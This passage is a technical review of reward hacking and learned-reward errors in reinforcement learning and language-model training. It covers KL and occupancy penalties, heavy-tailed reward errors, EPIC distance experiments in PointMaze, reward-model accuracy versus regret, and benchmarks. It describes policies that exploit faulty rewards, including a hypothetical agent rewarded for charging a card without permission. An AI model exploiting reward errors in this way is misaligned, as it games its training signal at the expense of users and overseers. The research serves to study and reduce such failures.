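| Learned reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
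| Penalty on occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the best penalty weight the researchers tried, which an engineer without the true reward would find harder to identify. However, the occupancy penalty worked well over a wider range of weights than the action penalty.

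A penalty on distance from the reference policy also discourages good changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in four small grid environments: a safe one, one that exploited the faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. With one way of choosing actions, such a weight existed in all ten runs in one environment and in no runs in the other three. With another, it existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four environments. If the exploiting policy earns more learned reward than the good policy and is no further from the reference, no weight can reverse their order. But the test covered only three fixed policies, and training with a penalty might find a better one between them.

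Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee by calculating the exact worst case among all true rewards with correlation r:

g ≥ rĝ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ĝ²).

In the example with r = 0.9, the new bound raises the guaranteed gain from 0.43 to 0.46. If the learned gain is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when ĝ² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so the new bound certifies the same policies with a larger guaranteed gain. Policies that Liu and colleagues trained to maximise the new bound had better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. Their average returns were also higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence than the worst-case result because the method optimises worst-case returns.

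### Heavy-tailed errors

The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Making a rare output a million times as common adds only about 14 to this logarithm, so the average hardly changes if the output is still rare afterwards.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make the penalty useless when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Suppose this chance is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises it to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. In each row of the table, the average learned reward rises by about 10 or more.

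| Error size t | Chance under reference policy | Chance under new policy | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 316 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 316,000 |

The 10 in this example could be any number. Some policy gets an enormous learned reward with almost no penalty, however heavily the developers weight the KL penalty. If the true reward is light-tailed, that policy's true return is no better than the reference policy's, because the two behave alike nearly all the time. A penalty on √χ² or a cap of C = 10 would rule out every policy in the table.

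The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true return arbitrarily high. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for mediocre outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high learned reward then yields mediocre outputs with large errors.

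Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models and found that their rewards seemed to have light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that 1% of the time used the best input they found would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The models were small, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

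Capping the learned reward removes the heavy tail but does not prevent every failure. In the earlier example, the automated judge never scored above 1, yet the model that maximises the judge's score minus a KL penalty of weight 1/β produced bad outputs 96% of the time.

### What engineers must know about deployment

Suppose the learned reward is too high by 1 in one corner of a building. At each step outside the corner, the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of entering it, and a new policy has a 1% chance. In training, the agent leaves the corner after one step, but in the deployment environment it gets stuck there permanently.

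| Environment | Time in corner, reference policy | Time in corner, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deployment | 9% | 50% |

(Times are discounted, with γ = 0.99.)

The new policy stays within the limit C = 10 in both environments. It does badly in deployment because the reference policy is no longer safe there, and a good record in training would not have revealed this. Engineers therefore need evidence of how the reference policy behaves in the deployment environment. Sometimes they already have it, for example when the reference policy is a factory's existing controller or the way people drive on the same roads. Checking a running policy is also easier than certifying a reward, because engineers only have to examine what happens.

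They also need the new policy's occupancies in deployment. Occupancies from the training environment can be wrong, and running the new policy to measure them risks the harm the limit is meant to prevent. An accurate simulator would help. Quantilising over whole policies avoids the measurement because its limit holds under any dynamics, but the trusted policies still have to be safe in deployment.

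Rare transitions take a long time to measure. If the reference policy makes a transition once in a million steps, engineers need several million steps to estimate how often it occurs. If the reference policy never makes the transition, no finite C allows it. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad for states and actions the reference policy never visits, without affecting the correlation.

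The correlation and the average error can change with the environment too, because both are averages over the reference policy's visits. In the building, the reference policy's average error rises from 0.001 per step in training to 0.09 in deployment, even though neither reward function changes.

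## What experiments show when policies or environments change

The theorems about unknown environments rely on worst cases, and ordinary changes, such as a wall in a new place or a different mix of questions, may do much less damage. In small simulations, researchers know the true reward, so they can measure how much of it an agent loses after such a change. With language models, most of the evidence concerns the narrower question of whether a learned reward that agrees with people on held-out data will also train a good model.

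### Do ordinary changes amplify reward errors?

#### A maze with a moved wall

Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulation where an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. The wall is in a different place in the test maze, so a policy from the training maze runs into it. The researchers therefore used each learned reward to train nine new policies in each maze, then scored those policies with the true reward.

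The experiments used four methods to learn rewards from simulated data. Regression fitted a network to the true rewards of individual transitions. Preference learning used comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which used 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. In AIRL, a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's, and the agent trains on a reward derived from this network. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the network and the agent, not to the choice of environment.

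The table also includes Mirage, an artificial reward the researchers created. They calculated the EPIC distances, which are unaffected by reward shaping and scale, using only transitions from the training maze.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
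| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances failed in both. A distance measured in one maze therefore gave useful information about the other. AIRL's failure was probably not due to an unlucky run, because the researchers had kept the best of five.

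But moving the wall didn't amplify any errors. None of these rewards led to a larger loss, measured against policies trained on the true reward, in the test maze than in the training maze. With the states-only AIRL reward, for example, the loss was 22 in the training maze and 16 in the test maze. This is encouraging, but amplification was unlikely to appear in this experiment. The agent could still reach the goal, so its best option remained available, and the rewards that failed in the test maze had already failed in the training maze.

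In the test maze, the preference reward produced better policies than the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can score higher on the true reward than the best one, so training on the true reward must have failed to find the best policy. Differences of about 1 in these returns may therefore reflect how easy a reward is to optimise rather than how accurate it is.

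#### Mirage and the choice of coverage

The Mirage reward function matches the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Under random coverage, its EPIC distance from the true reward was less than half that of the regression reward, but policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4 in the training maze instead of −5.5.

An agent acting at random rarely reaches the spot, which is far away on the other side of the wall. An expert heading for the goal is even less likely to pass it. When estimated from the expert's transitions, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself.

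The mixed coverage came from an agent that had a 5% chance at each step of switching between expert and random behaviour. The expert moves took it round the wall and the random moves took it off the direct route, so it visited the spot more often. The distance rose to 0.397, almost the same as for the states-only AIRL reward, and the two rewards produced about equally bad policies.

Even under random coverage, the wide confidence interval for Mirage's distance was a faint warning. It ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, while the interval for the regression reward was within 1% of its mean. An estimate with a tenfold range probably depends on a few rare transitions. With expert coverage, Mirage's whole interval was below 0.0001, so there was no warning.

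Mirage shows why the coverage constant K matters in practice. A policy optimised for Mirage goes to a place that a random agent almost never visits, so K is very large and the small distance guarantees very little. Choosing better coverage requires some idea of where the optimised policy will go. A mixture of expert and random behaviour was a good guess in this maze, but it would be a worse one in an environment where nobody knows which places the agent can reach.

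Another way to find out where a policy will go is to train it. Rollout evaluation does this with a new agent, and it exposes the error in Mirage immediately because the agent finds the overrated spot. However, it tests the reward only in the training maze.

Poor coverage can also mislead engineers about ordinary learned rewards. In one test, Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a square 0.09 wide that excluded the goal. The regression reward then measured farther from the true reward than the state-action AIRL reward did (0.705 versus 0.558), even though policies trained on the regression reward performed far better.

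#### Fresh agents on finished rewards

A change of policy can expose errors in a learned reward even when the environment stays the same. The agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so evaluating only those agents would not have revealed a problem with either reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards in the same maze got returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

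*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for preference learning. In a repeated loop, an agent collects behaviour, a simulated judge compares pairs of short segments, the algorithm updates the reward, and the agent trains on it. At the end, the researchers froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

One task was HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and loses reward for effort. The researchers varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but always used 2,000 comparisons. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they did better, but the fresh agents did worse.

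A possible reason is that, with 8 million steps, most segments in the comparison data came from an agent that already ran well, whereas with 1 million they covered a wide range of skill. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the 8-million-step reward is unreliable for the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

This could be because the learned reward is highest for the wrong behaviour, or because it is highest for good running but gives a fresh agent no useful guidance on how to get there. Scoring both agents with the frozen reward would help separate these explanations. If the fresh agent earns more learned reward than the original agent but runs worse, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If it earns less, it has failed to optimise the reward.

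A second task avoids this ambiguity because the researchers could calculate the fresh policy directly. The task is a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms joined by a gap two squares wide, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. When a single network represented the reward, some fresh policies did much better than the original agents, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original agents had mostly stayed in the inner room, so few comparisons involved the outer one. The network sometimes gave squares in the outer room a higher reward than any square in the inner room.

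Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Each network trained on a different resample of the comparisons, and their errors in the outer room partly cancelled out. Every fresh policy then did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

These failures don't always occur. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid with one goal, training the original agent for longer didn't noticeably worsen the fresh policies' performance, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps.

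The original agent's behaviour also determines which comparisons the reward is trained on. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent may come across a good state whose predicted reward is still arbitrary and probably too low. The agent then learns to avoid that state, so the judge sees few comparisons that could correct the error. Making the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected comparisons gave similar or better returns on all the tasks tested. These returns came from the original agents, so it is unclear how much the random actions would help fresh ones.

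#### A new starting state

Freire and colleagues also built a small task where only the starting state changes. An agent makes two moves, left or right, down a branching tree. The expert starts at the top and always goes right, reaching an end point worth 2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth −1.

The demonstrations contain nothing about that branch, and every method that relied on them failed. The methods that learned rewards for states and actions did worse than random choice, because the expert had always gone to the right and the learned rewards favoured doing so again.

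Only preference learning succeeded, but it had an important advantage because its comparisons came from behaviour that began at the learner's own starting state. The result is therefore better evidence for collecting data where the agent will act than for using comparisons instead of demonstrations.

#### What would settle the question

Rewards learned from narrow data can fail as soon as a new policy optimises them, and this has happened in ordinary simulations not designed to cause it. We have less evidence about rewards that have already passed a test with fresh agents. In PointMaze, such rewards still worked after the wall was moved. But in experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, rewards learned from one environment usually transferred worse than rewards learned from several, so ordinary changes to robots and mazes did expose some errors.

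A more decisive experiment would begin with many learned rewards that can each train a good agent from scratch in one environment. The researchers would choose changes to that environment before examining the rewards' errors. They might move walls, alter friction, change the starting states and remove the best goal. They would then train new agents after each change and measure relative regret. For comparison, they would also search for the environment where each reward performs worst.

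If the search found large losses but ordinary changes rarely caused them, the worst-case theorems would be a poor guide to everyday risk. Removing the best goal would probably be the hardest test.

 

### Does accuracy on held-out data predict performance?

#### Prompts, tools and users

For language models, the learned reward is usually another language model, called a reward model, which scores each response. Developers test it on pairs of responses that people or programs have already judged. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score.

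When a model answers a single question, the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is one action, after which the episode ends. The environment is then the distribution of prompts. If the prompts change from homework questions to medical ones, the model is in a new environment, even if nothing else has changed.

A multi-step agent's environment also includes the tools and users that respond to it. Suppose a reward model learned from records of a booking service that always asked for confirmation before charging a card. A high score for pressing "book" early did no harm there. If a new version of the service charges the card immediately, the same score rewards the agent for spending money without permission.

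Accuracy doesn't capture everything that matters for regret. Ranking two good answers in the wrong order lowers accuracy as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a good one. Accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test, and training may lead the model to produce very different ones.

#### From accuracy to regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data but reversed a different share of the judgements for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised a language model on the learned reward and measured how much of the possible improvement in true reward it achieved.

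The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to go with better performance, but those with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

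Best-of-N is easier to predict than PPO partly because it limits optimisation. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so N acts like the cap C on departures from a reference policy. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the original model, so their training had no such limit.

The most informative test pairs also depended on the optimisation method. The reward model's accuracy best predicted performance on pairs of middling and poor responses for best-of-N, and on pairs of very good and middling responses for PPO. Stronger optimisation produces better responses, and the reward model has to make finer distinctions between them.

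The correlation between test accuracy and PPO performance fell steadily as the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts. Paraphrasing had less effect on the correlation for best-of-N. Matching the subject of the test prompts to the task didn't reliably help predict PPO performance, since accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO performance on mathematics.

A simple model shows what accuracy would mean under ideal conditions. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of any gain in learned reward that is real. Then

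accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

| Accuracy | Share of the learned gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this model, stronger optimisation never lowers the true reward, but in the experiments it sometimes did. With one reward model as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as best-of-N optimisation became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned rewards. Real errors may be even less regular, because these reward models differed only in how many training judgements the researchers had randomly reversed.

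#### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Training a language model can go badly even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this using reward variance, which is how much scores differ among the responses the language model is likely to produce. When those scores are nearly equal, training has almost no signal.

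Suppose a language model gives a good or a mediocre response with equal probability, and very rarely a terrible one.

| Response | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 0 |
| Terrible | −1 | 0.5 |

The accurate model gets all three comparisons right, but its variance is only about 0.000025. The less accurate one scores the terrible response above the mediocre one, but its variance is 0.25, or 10,000 times as large. With plain gradient steps of the same size and no penalty, learning to prefer the good response takes about 100 times as long with the accurate model.

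Razin and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether true or learned, by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it is about 22 times as high for the accurate model here. They also show that the best reward model can depend on the language model, because a reward model may give different scores to one language model's typical responses but nearly the same score to all of another's.

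The experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory. In some cases a learned reward produced better results than the true reward because the learned reward had higher variance.

An experiment that stops after a fixed amount of training may not show whether a policy is learning slowly or learning the wrong thing. More training would eventually help with the accurate reward model in the table, but it could do harm with a reward model that gives its highest score to a terrible response.

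#### How far benchmark scores carry over

Researchers have disagreed about whether benchmarks for reward models are useful. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that higher scores on its benchmark were associated with larger gains from best-of-N in code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then a standard benchmark, were associated with language models that performed worse after training.

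*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on seven tasks.

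They then used 17 reward models to train that language model with PPO. It scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
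| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

"Same lineage" means that the developers built the reward model from the same family of models as the language model it trained. (The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the PPO scores.)

The benchmark identified very poor reward models, but it didn't help choose among the decent ones. In the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the language model only from 54.1 to 54.5, although it was the best of the 17 reward models for best-of-16 sampling.

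Across the 14 reward models that weren't deliberately poor, the correlation between benchmark score and performance after PPO is about −0.72. The highest scorers happened to come from a different lineage, which seems to have mattered more than their accuracy, so the correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model didn't remove the gap.

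The cause is still unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own base model, but that alone doesn't explain such a large effect. Low reward variance is another possible cause, and measuring the variance for each pair of models would test it.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so the table wouldn't show any decline after that point. For best-of-16, they deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger models gave so many correct responses that it mattered little which one was chosen.

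#### Agents that take many steps

Researchers began publishing more tests for tool-using agents in 2026. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) evaluates reward models that judge individual steps, such as a single tool call. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests reward models on comparing whole records of an agent's work, including its planning, error recovery and handling of unsafe requests. Accuracy on recorded behaviour has the same limitation for these agents as in chat, and new tools can respond in ways that the records don't include.

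Kulkarni (2026), in *TIER*, describes a reward error that grows with task length. Some training methods reward an agent for following a reference solution, which penalises other solutions that work equally well. A task with five steps and two good choices at each has 32 good solutions, but the reference contains only one. On tasks of one to six steps, the performance of agents trained this way collapsed after the fourth step.

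Kulkarni's alternative checks whether each call has the right format, fits the tool's specification and runs successfully, and whether the final answer is correct. Agents trained on it were over 90% accurate at every length. Because the reward comes from running the tools, it can adapt when a tool's interface changes. It is less useful for goals that a program can't check, since a call that charges the wrong card, for example, may run without error.

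#### Which experiment would decide it

A reward model's held-out accuracy is good evidence of how well it will work under mild optimisation on similar prompts. It is much weaker evidence of how well it will work in reinforcement learning, where the language model's lineage, the training prompts and the spread of the reward model's scores can all matter more than accuracy. None of the PPO results above shows how a reward model's errors affect an agent after its tools change.

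A direct test would use tasks where a program can check the true result. Researchers would train copies of one language model with many reward models, then repeat the training with new prompts and altered tools. They would measure each reward model's accuracy on the original test pairs, on pairs from the new environment, and on pairs of responses from the trained models. They would also compare the trained models at equal distances from the original model, to avoid mistaking slow learning for a bad reward.

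Developers could rely on ordinary held-out tests if accuracy on the original pairs predicted regret after the change. If only accuracy on the trained models' own responses predicted it, developers would have to train a model in the new environment before they could tell whether its reward was safe to optimise.
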